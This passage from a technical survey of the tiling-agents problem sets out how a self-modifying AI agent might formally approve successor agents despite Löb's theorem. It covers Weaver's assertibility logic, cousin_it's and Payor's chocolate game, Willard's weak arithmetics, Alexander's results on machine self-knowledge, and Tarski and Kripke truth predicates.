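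The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "φ or not φ" for every sentence φ. Weaver chose it because one argument's validity may depend on the validity of a second, which depends on the first, so there may be no fact about whether a given sentence is assertible. The liar sentence gives a formal reason too. If the system assumed that L is either assertible or not, 0 = 1 would be assertible in both cases. If L is assertible, then L and ¬L both are, since the system has proved ¬L. If L is not assertible, then L is true, which contradicts ¬L. For ordinary sentences of arithmetic, which do not contain ■, Weaver adds "φ or not φ" back as an axiom.

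### How the system vouches for itself

Let S be any theory of arithmetic that extends PA. Weaver's system S■ adds to S the six axioms above, induction for formulas that contain ■, and a "jump" axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture already implies this for each axiom separately, but there are infinitely many axioms, and the jump axiom covers them all in a single sentence.

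S■ then proves that every theorem of S■ is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line:

- If a line is an axiom, it is assertible by the jump axiom. The jump axiom itself is assertible by capture.
- If a line follows from two earlier lines, ψ and ψ → χ, then both of these are assertible, and by axiom 5 so is χ. Axiom 4 handles lines that begin with "for every n".
- By induction on the length of the proof, its last line is assertible.

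S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As in the third situation above, it proves that for every number g there is a proof that g does not code a contradiction. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by axiom 4 so is the statement that no number codes a contradiction.

This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem because S■ proves only that its consistency is assertible. S■ could prove that it is consistent only by removing the ■, and no axiom allows this.

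A system could achieve this trivially by treating everything as assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver rules this out with a second theorem. If S is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S■ does not prove φ preceded by any number of ■'s, including none. Weaver proves this by defining falsity in stages. At stage 0, no sentence of the form ■ψ counts as false. At each later stage, ■ψ counts as false if ψ was false at the stage before. Since φ is false at stage 0, ■φ is false at stage 1, ■■φ at stage 2, and so on. Weaver then shows that no theorem of S■ is false at any stage.

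### Acting on what is assertible

The new rule is that whenever φ would allow an action, ■φ allows it too. This covers all four situations. In the first two, M knows □φ, and since every theorem is assertible, it can conclude ■φ. In the third, M knows that each φ(n) has a proof, so each φ(n) is assertible, and by axiom 4 the general statement is assertible. In the fourth, M knows "φ or □φ". φ gives ■φ by capture, and □φ gives it because every theorem is assertible.

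M cannot use the rule to delete references to proof wherever they occur. For example, M cannot start from "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1" and derive that "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" is assertible, because axiom 5 does not turn an implication between two ■-sentences into an assertible implication.

If S is sound, a designer can be confident in this rule for sentences of arithmetic, since S■ never proves that a false sentence is assertible. M cannot justify the rule to itself in this way, because that would require ■φ → φ. M follows the rule because its designers built it in. The designers need S to be sound, not merely consistent. If S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", S■ is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and M may then do anything.

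### Why handing over control is harder

In these situations, M seeks permission for one particular action, but the extra ■ becomes a problem when an agent has to approve all of a successor's later decisions.

Suppose each agent may act once it has proved that its action makes ■G true, where G is the goal. The parent knows that its successor will act only on such a proof. Since theorems are assertible, the parent can conclude that ■G is assertible, which is written ■■G. But its own rule requires ■G, and it cannot remove the extra ■. If the successor's rule requires k ■'s, the parent obtains k + 1. Allowing any number of ■'s does not help, because the parent would know only that its successor had found a proof for some k, and its own rule requires a proof for a specific k. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes the same failure for ordinary provability predicates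 and calls it "proof stacking".

Each agent's rule should therefore allow one more ■ than its successor's. With ordinary numbers, the count would eventually reach zero. Weaver avoids this by adding infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite selection, so adding them does not make a consistent theory inconsistent.

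Agent Mᵢ may take an action if it proves that the action leads to G preceded by κᵢ copies of ■. The first agent, M₁, approves the second as follows:

1. If M₁ activates M₂, then M₂ will take some action n. (M₁ has to prove this separately.)
2. M₂ takes action n only if the theory proves "if M₂ takes action n, then G with κ₂ copies of ■".
3. Since theorems are assertible, this conditional sentence is assertible.
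4. M₂ does take action n, so by capture it is assertible that it does.
5. By axiom 5, G with κ₂ copies of ■ is assertible. This adds one ■, which makes κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ copies, as M₁'s rule requires.

M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way. All the agents use the same theory and differ only in their rules for acting. The rules appear to become stricter from each agent to the next, but Weaver regards them as effectively equivalent because the κᵢ have no definite values. One might think of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem of delegated action, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pose it, has any standard solution.

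The example of the agent with the button shows that this licence is too weak. Pressing the button achieves G, and applying capture repeatedly then gives as many copies of ■ as the rule requires. Each agent can therefore prove that its successor will be able to act, and by the argument above it may leave the pressing to that successor. Every agent may do the same, so they can all wait. Fallenstein and Soares use this example as the test for any remedy.

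There is a more basic difficulty. Weaver assumes, without proving it, that both theorems about S■ still hold after the addition of the κᵢ. The first does, but the second does not:

1. For every number n, the theory proves κ₁ > n, by combining the first n + 1 equations. It can also prove this general fact about its own proofs.
2. Since theorems are assertible, for every number n it is assertible that κ₁ > n.
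3. By axiom 4, it is assertible that κ₁ is greater than every number.
4. κ₁ is itself a number, so if it were greater than every number, it would be greater than itself. The theory proves that this is absurd, so by capture and axiom 5 it is assertible that 0 = 1.

Everything follows from 0 = 1, so the theory also proves that G is assertible, with κ₁ or any other number of copies of ■, whatever the agent does. Every action then satisfies the rule, including opening all the gates of the dam at once. The theory may still be consistent, but satisfying the rule is no longer a reason to act. A designer could stop the derivation by using only finitely many constants, κ₁ to κ_N. Ordinary numbers can satisfy the equations for these constants, but the line then has at most N agents, as in a finite tower. Weaver's solution to the four original problems does not use the κᵢ, so this difficulty does not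 affect it.

### A game with two questions

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, written in 2017 by the forum user cousin_it, reduces the problem to a small game. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. To avoid questions of computing time, cousin_it lets X find out at once whether PA proves a given sentence.

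A program can win by taking the chocolate and refusing every successor, but then it can never improve. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself. In a comment on Fallenstein's 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected to solutions that give a program's own code special treatment. Such an agent trusts its copy when it modifies itself, but would not trust the same copy if it built it out of transistors, because building it would count as an ordinary action in the world.

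A third program accepts Y if PA proves that Y wins. It is more flexible but cannot accept itself, for the same reason that A cannot approve B. The next program, X, uses a relative condition and accepts Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. By the definition of winning, if X accepts Y and X wins, then Y wins. So if PA proved that X accepts Y, it would also prove "if X wins, then Y wins", and X would accept Y. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y, even if Y refuses chocolate.

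cousin_it's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. The Löbian argument now falls one step short: if X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps, and the rule requires n.

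X accepts itself, because it cannot lose in fewer steps than itself. According to cousin_it, X also accepts modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. If PA is sound, X wins. X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Any successor it accepts therefore cannot lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two steps, and so on. X cannot use this argument, because it depends on the soundness of PA.

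### Proving that there will be a proof

James Payor uses the same game in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) but changes the definition of a good program instead of comparing programs with each other. Payor first calls a program X good if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with X takes the chocolate. A program that accepts a successor Y when there is a proof that Y is good cannot prove itself good, because it would have to prove that every program with a proof of goodness is in fact good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to proving that the theory is consistent.

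Payor's new definition puts the second requirement inside a provability predicate:

X is good* if X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, the theory proves that Y is good*.

The definition refers to itself only inside "the theory proves", so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a definition exists. A commenter noted that all such definitions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem, having first worried that there might be many and that agents using different ones would distrust each other.

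Now let X take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when the theory proves that Y is good*. To show that X is good*, one has to show that if the theory proves that Y is good*, then the theory proves that Y is good*. This is trivial, so X accepts itself. It also accepts the original program and every successor that program would accept.

According to Payor, the first program fails because it tries to prove in advance, with a fixed-length proof, that all later proofs are trustworthy, however long they are. The new program shows only that each successor will come with its own proof. At the dam, A would approve B because B's code makes B find a proof before each handover. A would not have to establish that the conclusions of those proofs are true.

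Payor does not claim that the idea is new, since another forum user had proposed it 13 years earlier. Payor also concedes that it is brittle. The idea works because the definition of good* adds a provability predicate exactly where the successor searches for a proof. X rejects a program that accepts Y once it has proved that a proof of Y's goodness* exists, even though this program looks like a reasonable successor. To accept it, X would have to show that whenever the theory proves that a proof exists, a proof really exists, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Payor says that the change was designed by hand for one problem and should instead emerge from a better theory of how a system can know about itself.

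Both cousin_it's program and Payor's need more than a consistent theory. Suppose they use PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory proves that it proves everything, including that every program is good*. Payor's program will then accept any Y that provably takes the chocolate, even if Y then accepts a successor that refuses the chocolate. cousin_it's program also accepts such a Y, because the theory wrongly proves that the program itself loses in two steps, and Y does no worse.

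1-consistency is enough to prevent this if a finite computation can confirm each acceptance, as it can when programs accept a successor only after finding a proof. Suppose Payor's program accepts Y and Y accepts Z. The theory can verify that Y accepts Z, so it proves that there is a proof that Z is good*. This is a Σ1 sentence, and the Σ1 theorems of a 1-consistent theory are true, so the proof exists. The theory therefore proves that Z takes the chocolate, and since the theory is consistent, Z does. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the chain. A designer who believes that PA is 1-consistent has good reason to let either program choose its successors.

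That reason depends on the kind of goal. In the game, each program has to take the chocolate itself, so there is something to check at every step. An agent with the button has to press it only once, so it would need a rule with "or" in place of "and". *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes such a rule, under which an action is acceptable if it is safe or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves that every action is acceptable, safe or not. In the button case, waiting would be acceptable if the agent at the next step either presses the button or has a proof that waiting again is acceptable. The theory proves this for every step, so no agent has to press the button.

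## Reasoners that can affirm their own consistency or truthfulness

Payor's and cousin_it's programs keep an ordinary theory and change the claim a successor must satisfy. Another option is to change the reasoner so that Löb's theorem does not apply to it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* lists four conditions that together produce the theorem. One is self-reference, which the diagonal lemma supplies in arithmetic. The others are the derivability conditions D1 to D3, which logicians of knowledge and belief call necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. An agent with positive introspection, for example, believes that it believes φ whenever it believes φ. A reasoner that lacks one of the four conditions may be able to affirm its own consistency, or even its own truthfulness, without contradiction.

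### Arithmetic without multiplication

Logicians call an operation total if it gives a result for every input. PA proves that adding 1, addition and multiplication are all total. (Logicians call adding 1 the successor function, which is unrelated to successor agents.) Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sorts weaker theories by which of these operations they treat as total. A theory can express multiplication as a relation, "x times y is z", and prove that 7 times 8 is 56 without proving or disproving that every two numbers have a product. If it also leaves open whether every number has a next one, it cannot rule out that the numbers stop somewhere.

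A theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product cannot use the ordinary argument for distribution, which joins a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ. Proofs are coded as numbers, and the code of the joined proof has about as many digits as the two original codes put together. Multiplication produces numbers of that size but addition does not, since the product of two 1,000-digit numbers can have 2,000 digits, while their sum has at most 1,001. The ordinary argument for positive introspection fails too, because a proof that p codes a proof is longer than the proof that p codes.

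In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) uses this gap to build theories that affirm their own consistency. Two of these, built on PA, are IS(PA), which treats addition as total, and ISREF(PA), which does not treat even adding 1 as total. Their basic functions, such as subtraction and division, never give a result larger than their largest input. Both theories prove every Π1 theorem of PA, rewritten in terms of these functions. IS(PA) also has an axiom that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the axioms of IS(PA), including this one.

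Stephen Kleene had shown that one can add such an axiom to any theory, but the result is usually inconsistent. Willard proves that IS(PA) and ISREF(PA) are consistent if PA is. The argument for ISREF(PA) is short. According to its axioms about itself, if Ψ has a proof that contains no number above n, and n + 1 exists, then Ψ is true when its variables range only from 0 to n. Suppose one of these axioms is false.

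1. Some Ψ then has a proof that mentions no number above n, although Ψ is false in the finite world of the numbers 0 to n. Choose the smallest such n.
2. At least one axiom used in the proof must be false in this finite world.
3. It cannot be an ordinary axiom. The ordinary axioms are true Π1 sentences, and their functions never lead out of the finite world, so they remain true there.
4. It must therefore be one of the axioms about ISREF(PA) itself. But for that axiom to fail inside the finite world, there must be a counterexample with a number smaller than n, which contradicts the choice of n.

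The axiom "every number has a next one" would spoil step 3, because n has no next number in the finite world.

### How far the exceptions go

The two theories affirm the reliability of different kinds of proof. A Hilbert-style proof is a list of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, typically by the rule that φ and φ → ψ give ψ. It can therefore prove a lemma once and use it repeatedly. A semantic tableau starts from the negation of the theorem and splits it, together with the axioms, into simpler sentences and separate cases, until every case contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux have no rule for using lemmas, so they can be much longer than Hilbert-style proofs.

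Tableau and Hilbert-style methods prove the same theorems, so a theory with no tableau proof of 0 = 1 has no Hilbert-style proof of it either. But a weak theory may be unable to prove that the methods agree. IS(PA) proves only that it has no tableau proof of 0 = 1, whereas ISREF(PA) proves that it has no Hilbert-style proof of 0 = 1.

Neither theory can be made much stronger. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs if it proves that every number has a next one and its addition and multiplication relations obey the usual laws. ISREF(PA) would become inconsistent if it could also prove that every number has a next one. For tableaux, Willard extended work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski to show that no natural theory with an axiom that multiplication is total can prove its own consistency. Willard also describes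 an unusual theory that proves multiplication is total instead of assuming it. This theory can prove its own consistency under Herbrand's proof method, a relative of tableaux in which only axioms can serve as intermediate steps.

Even a change that adds no theorems can end a system's exception to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) considers tableaux in which any sentence of the form "φ or not φ" may appear as an axiom. Ordinary tableaux already prove all these sentences, but having them as axioms shortens other proofs, which is enough for Gödel's theorem to apply again.

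Some theories keep multiplication but prove less about themselves. Pudlák showed that essentially every theory with finitely many axioms can prove that no number in a certain range codes a tableau proof of a contradiction. For each particular number, the theory proves that it lies in the range, but the theory may be unable to prove that all numbers do. Sergei Artemov divides PA into an increasing series of parts. For each part, PA proves that it does not yield 0 = 1, but no single theorem of PA covers all the parts. An agent using PA could therefore prove that a successor confined to one of these parts is consistent, but not that a successor using all of PA is.

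### Approving a successor in a weak theory

ISREF(PA) proves □φ → φ for every Σ1 sentence φ in its language, including false ones such as 0 = 1. Löb's theorem therefore fails for it, and an agent that uses ISREF(PA) can approve some successors that use the same theory. Suppose agent A wants the water to stay below the crest for the next million steps, and a calculation of known length settles what its successor B will do. For each of B's possible actions, the sentence "if B takes this action, the water stays below the crest for a million steps" is bounded, and therefore Σ1. ISREF(PA) proves that each of these sentences is true if it is provable, so A can approve B.

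The agent does worse with the goal that the water stays below the crest at every step. In PA, adding the theory's consistency as an axiom is enough to prove □φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. The argument for this joins a proof of φ to a refutation of φ, but ISREF(PA) cannot prove that the joined proof exists. Willard shows that a consistent theory cannot prove □φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ if it proves PA's Π1 theorems, rewritten as above. This holds even if the theory does not treat adding 1 as total.

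ISREF(PA) instead has what Willard calls the tangibility reflection principle, under which a φ that has a proof holds up to any number with at least two more numbers after it. Every number has two more after it, but ISREF(PA) cannot prove this. If B proves that the water is below the crest at every step, A can conclude this only for steps that have at least two later ones, but A's own rule requires it for every step. If both agents' rules required it only for those steps, A's conclusion would again fall a few steps short, much as κ drops to κ − 1 in parametric polymorphism.

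Weak arithmetic also makes it harder to design B. IS(PA) can prove that a multiplication program never gives a wrong answer, but it cannot prove that the program always gives an answer, because that would amount to proving that multiplication is total. An engineer would normally want to know that a controller reaches a decision on every input, and A could not prove this for many ordinary algorithms.

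The same weakness protects the agent with the button. If PA is consistent, every theorem of ISREF(PA) is true, so it is impossible for every agent to prove that the button will be pressed and therefore wait. The argument for waiting must fail somewhere, perhaps because the theory cannot prove that the next agent's calculation will finish.

Willard grants that these systems are "awkward in some serious respects". He is interested in them partly because people seem to rely on their own consistency whenever they think, and he wants to explain how they can. The systems offer a partial answer, but they are poorly suited to engineering.

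### Knowing one's own code

Another group of results keeps full arithmetic and asks what a machine can know about itself. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, identifies a machine with the list of sentences that it knows, which a computer can print. The sentences are about arithmetic and about the machine's own knowledge, with Kφ for "the machine knows φ". The machine knows PA and basic logic, and everything it knows is true. It might also know two things about itself:

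- Its truthfulness: for every φ, it knows that if Kφ, then φ.
- Its code: for some particular program e, it knows for every φ that Kφ holds exactly when e prints φ.

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no such machine can know both. Alexander gives a shorter proof:

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence φ equivalent to "program e does not print φ".
2. Since the machine knows that it is program e, it knows that φ is equivalent to ¬Kφ.
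3. Suppose φ is false. Then Kφ holds, and by truthfulness φ is true. So φ must be true.
4. The machine knows everything used in step 3, including its own truthfulness, so it can repeat the argument. It therefore knows φ.
5. Program e then prints φ, which makes φ false.

A machine can know that it is truthful if it does not know its own code. The knowledge operator K is not a formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma does not provide a sentence equivalent to "the machine does not know this sentence." Once the machine learns its code, it can translate K into arithmetic, and the lemma then provides such a sentence. In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one.

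*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) shows that a machine can also know its code without knowing that it is truthful. For each number n, let Σ(n) consist of Peano arithmetic, some basic laws of knowledge and the statement "I know exactly what program n prints". A computer can take n and write a program that prints everything that follows from Σ(n). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n this new program prints the same sentences as program n. The statement is then true of a machine that knows exactly those sentences. Everything this machine knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true.

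Program A at the dam can read its own source code, so it cannot have a general assurance that it is truthful. If an agent of Carlson's kind, which knows that it is truthful, finds its source code, it can still trust the program it was before the discovery. But what it has learned makes it a different program, a stronger reasoner that trusts a weaker one, as in a tower of theories.

To approve a successor, an agent needs to know the successor's code and that the successor is truthful. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) finds families of true theories that state such facts about each other, arranged in an order with no infinite descent. In one family, each theory states the code of every theory, including its own, and the truthfulness of those below it. In another, each theory states its own truthfulness and both the code and truthfulness of those below it, but it states only that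 it has a code, not what that code is. An agent of either kind can fully check a successor lower in the order.

An agent of Carlson's kind can know that it is truthful. But if it also knows basic facts about ordinal notations, the limit on ordinal measures prevents it from knowing that an exact copy is truthful once it has read the copy's code, even if it does not realize that the code is its own. Alexander also proves that some orders with endless descents are possible if agents lack those facts. The proof is indirect and gives no example, so an agent cannot use it to work out which successor to build.

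### Giving up introspection

Logics of knowledge and belief usually leave out self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that a model of a human-like reasoner has to include them, since people can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". With self-reference added, the standard logics of knowledge (S5 and S4) and belief (KD45) meet all four conditions for Löb's theorem, as does a combined logic by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann. The theorem then contradicts their axioms that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent.

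The paper proposes two logics without positive introspection. Both keep the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes φ cannot believe that it fails to know φ. In the weaker one, an agent that believes φ cannot know that it fails to know φ.

A small example shows that Löb's theorem fails for belief without introspection. Suppose an agent thinks it is in a situation where p is false and it does not believe p. It then believes "if I believe p, then p is true", because it thinks the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem would then require it to believe p, but it does not.

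Both proposed logics are still inconsistent if self-reference extends to knowledge, because Alexander's argument does not use positive introspection. The paper's own example is a sentence about knowledge. Let φ be equivalent to "I do not know φ". If the agent knew φ, then φ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know φ, which is φ itself. By necessitation, it also proves that the agent knows φ, which is a contradiction.

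Limiting self-reference to belief would block this argument, but would not let A approve B. In these logics an agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, but A needs to believe that whatever a reasoner like itself believes is true. Write Bφ for "I believe φ", and suppose we add B(Bφ → φ) as an axiom for every φ. Let φ now be equivalent to "I do not believe φ":

1. The agent believes this equivalence and Bφ → φ. Together they imply φ, so the logic proves Bφ.
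2. By necessitation, the logic proves that the agent believes Bφ.
3. Since the agent believes φ and the equivalence, it also believes ¬Bφ.
4. Its beliefs are therefore contradictory, but the logic has an axiom that they are consistent.

This derivation does not use positive introspection. Dropping that principle removes Löb's theorem, but A still cannot have the general trust it needs.

A designer also cannot always choose to drop positive introspection. If A's beliefs are the sentences that a certain program prints, and A knows this program and reasons in PA, then positive introspection is a theorem, for the same reason that provability in PA meets D3. To avoid it, the designer would have to hide the program from A or weaken A's arithmetic, but A needs both the program and the arithmetic to examine the code of a successor built like itself.

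## Levels of truth for a successor's language

An agent A that keeps its full arithmetic and its knowledge of its own code can still add a symbol for truth to its language. A can then state global reflection for B's theory, the single sentence that everything B proves is true. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, calls this the most natural way to express that a theory is trustworthy. The successors A can approve then depend on the axioms for the truth symbol.

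### The first two levels

Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. L₁ adds a predicate Tr₀, where Tr₀(x) means that x is the code of a true sentence of L₀. L₂ adds a predicate Tr₁ for the true sentences of L₁, and so on. These languages form the Tarski hierarchy. Hrubeš builds the first levels this way in *On the hierarchies of universal predicates*, but knows of no attempt by Tarski to repeat the step.

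The simplest axioms for Tr₀ would be the T-sentences, Tr₀(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, one for each sentence φ of L₀. But adding them to PA yields no new theorems of arithmetic. Any proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, and PA can define a partial truth predicate that satisfies all of them. Replacing Tr₀ with that predicate turns the proof into a proof in PA. The T-sentences also do not prove general laws, such as the law that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are.

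The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives six stronger axioms, which turn Tarski's definition of truth into general laws about all sentences of L₀:

1. An atomic sentence, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is true exactly when a calculation confirms it.
2. ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true.
3. "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both φ and ψ are true.
4. "φ or ψ" is true exactly when at least one of them is true.
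5. "For every x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n.
6. "For some x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for some number n.

The theory CT ("compositional truth") adds these axioms to PA and allows induction for every formula of L₁, including those that contain Tr₀.

The second-level truth predicate, Tr₁, obeys the same six laws for the sentences of L₁. An added law covers the new atomic sentences by making "Tr₀(n)" true₁ exactly when Tr₀(n) holds. In the dam example, Tr₀ can apply to "the gate closes after every alarm", and Tr₁ can apply to "everything PA proves is true₀".

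### Proving PA sound from one level up

CT proves that every theorem of PA is true:

1. The basic axioms of PA, such as "for every x, x + 0 = x", are true by the laws above.
2. The induction axioms are true as well. Let φ(x) be any formula of L₀, and suppose that φ(0) is true and that φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. The property "φ(n) is true" contains Tr₀, and CT has induction for it, so φ(n) is true for every n. By law 5, "for every x, φ(x)" is true.
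3. The rules of proof preserve truth. For example, if φ and φ → ψ are true, laws 2 and 4 imply that ψ is true, because φ → ψ amounts to "¬φ or ψ".
4. Take any PA-proof. Each line is true if all earlier lines are, so by induction on the lines, the last one is true. The property "line k is true" again contains Tr₀.

Since 0 = 1 is not true, CT also proves that PA is consistent.

If A reasons in CT and B in PA, A can now approve B. A knows that B moves a gate only when PA proves the move safe, and A has proved that PA's theorems are true, however many quantifiers they contain. A can also approve some stronger successors. A's proof implies that the theory that adds uniform reflection for PA has only true axioms, so step 4 applies to it too. The same reasoning covers every finite level of a tower built on PA.

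### Why the proof needs induction for truth

Suppose the designers add the six laws but allow induction only for formulas without Tr₀. Steps 2 and 4 then fail. Adding the axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true easily repairs step 2. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) proves that the resulting theory still has no arithmetical theorems beyond those of PA. It therefore cannot prove PA consistent, and step 4 still fails. A can go through a particular fifty-line proof and conclude that the last line is true, but it cannot conclude this about all proofs at once, which it has to do before it hands over the gates.

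The Stanford Encyclopedia describes what can go wrong without induction for Tr₀. The axioms of PA allow interpretations in which some numbers are larger than every ordinary number. If a is such a number, the disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" with a parts may be true. By law 4, removing its first part leaves another true disjunction, and no ordinary number of removals reaches the end. The whole disjunction is true although every part is false, much as each agent with the button believes that someone will press it although nobody does.

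Ruling out this oddity is enough to restore the soundness proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ali Enayat and Fedor Pakhomov showed that it suffices to add that a disjunction of any finite length is true exactly when one of its parts is. Later work found that it is enough to add that a true disjunction has a true part. The converse, that a disjunction with a true part is true, adds no arithmetical theorems.

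The proof above needs induction only for Σ1 formulas containing the truth predicate, and *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) notes that this already gives the consistency of PA. Henryk Kotlarski argued in 1986 that induction for bounded formulas suffices, but around 2012 Richard Heck and Albert Visser found a gap in the argument. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) proves that bounded induction yields arithmetical theorems that PA does not prove, and Łełyk later proved that it yields the full soundness of PA.

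### Why CT cannot do this for itself

Now suppose B also reasons in CT. A cannot repeat step 1, because the axioms of CT contain Tr₀ and the six laws do not determine whether Tr₀ applies to such sentences. If the designers added T-sentences for every sentence of L₁, the liar paradox would make the theory inconsistent. A needs Tr₁ to call CT's axioms true. The theory at the next level, with induction for Tr₁, proves CT sound by the same four steps, but A would then be reasoning in L₂.

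A could require only that CT's arithmetical theorems are true₀, which it can state in L₁. But this statement implies that CT is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem CT cannot prove its own consistency. So an agent can certify a successor whose language lies below its own, but not one that shares its full vocabulary and its theory.

In an intermediate case, B has Tr₀ and the six laws but no induction for Tr₀. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* shows that a weak arithmetic can prove that all of B's arithmetical theorems are theorems of PA. A, reasoning in CT, can therefore trust everything B concludes about the gates, but A still has no sentence that covers B's conclusions about truth.

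An agent that approves successors only by moving down this hierarchy loses one truth predicate with each successor, so it runs out of levels, as it would in a finite tower of theories.

### One predicate for all levels

Fixed levels also cause trouble when two speakers talk about each other. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, imagines that Dean calls everything Nixon says about Watergate false, while Nixon says the same of Dean. If each use of "false" has a fixed level, at most one of these statements can apply to the other. Yet if Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is clearly false.

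Kripke therefore uses a single predicate "true", which can apply to sentences that contain it but leaves some sentences without a truth value. Consider four sentences, adapted from Kripke's examples:

- (a) Snow is white.
- (b) Some sentence in today's newspaper is true.
- (c) Sentence (b) is true.
- (d) Sentence (d) is not true.

Suppose the newspaper contains sentence (a). At the start, it is undecided which sentences "true" applies to. Sentence (a) does not contain the word "true", so we can evaluate it anyway, and it is true. At the next stage, "true" applies to (a), which makes (b) true. One stage later, "true" applies to (b), which makes (c) true. Sentence (d) never gets a value, because it would need to have one already.

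Kripke's rules make a disjunction true as soon as one part is true, even if the other is undecided. A "for every" sentence is false as soon as one instance is false, and true only when all instances are true. Under these rules, deciding more sentences never changes an earlier verdict. The stages continue through the infinite ordinals, but eventually a stage adds no new verdicts. For arithmetic, this happens at the smallest ordinal that has no notation.

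The final stage is a fixed point, where "φ is true" and φ always have the same value or both lack one. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has received a value by this stage. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, but declaring it true or false at the start leads to a different fixed point. The liar sentence (d) has no value at any fixed point.

This language can express the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. For example, "x is true₀" becomes "x is true and does not contain the word 'true'".

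Some facts about the language's sentences still cannot be stated in the language itself. Sentence (d) never becomes true, but "(d) is not true" is (d) itself, which has no truth value. We can state the fact only in the richer language we use to describe the construction, and Kripke concedes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. One could stipulate that "true" is false of every undecided sentence. Sentence (d) would then count as not true, but "true" would no longer express truth for the altered language.

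### Why Kripke's predicate does not help A approve B

A program needs axioms for Kripke's truth predicate rather than a description of the infinitely many stages that define it. The best-known axioms form the Kripke–Feferman theory, KF. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, KF recovers the levels of Tarski's hierarchy below the ordinal ε₀, so an agent that uses KF could approve successors at any of those levels.

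KF can also express the claim that everything KF proves is true, but a common version of the theory, which rules out sentences that are both true and false, refutes this claim. KF uses classical logic, so it proves "the liar sentence or its negation". This version also proves that the disjunction is not true, because neither part is. An agent that uses this version can therefore refute the claim it wanted to prove about its successor.

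In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver argues more generally that a truth predicate does not solve the problem of the machine that has proved "φ or □φ" but may not act on it. A predicate from Tarski's hierarchy covers only proofs in the original theory, but the proof of φ that the machine expects may use the new predicate. Kripke's predicate does not solve the problem either. However well the added axioms capture truth, the result is another theory with its own provability predicate, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

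### Turning the hierarchy upside down

The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries to avoid running out of levels by borrowing the idea behind the endless chains of theories, which its author calls waterfalls. The language has infinitely many predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂, …, but each now covers the levels with higher indices:

Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, if φ contains only predicates Trₘ with m > n

An agent with all the predicates could use Tr₀ to speak about a successor that has Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on. The successor lacks Tr₀ but still has infinitely many predicates.

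Kripke noted that one can construct a descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, but did not know whether such a chain could produce ungrounded sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* reports that Visser later showed that it can. Stephen Yablo's paradox uses an infinite list of sentences. In the version for this chain of languages, Yₙ is the sentence "for every m > n, Yₘ is not trueₘ".

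1. Suppose Yₙ. Then Yₙ₊₁ is not trueₙ₊₁, so by the schema Yₙ₊₁ does not hold.
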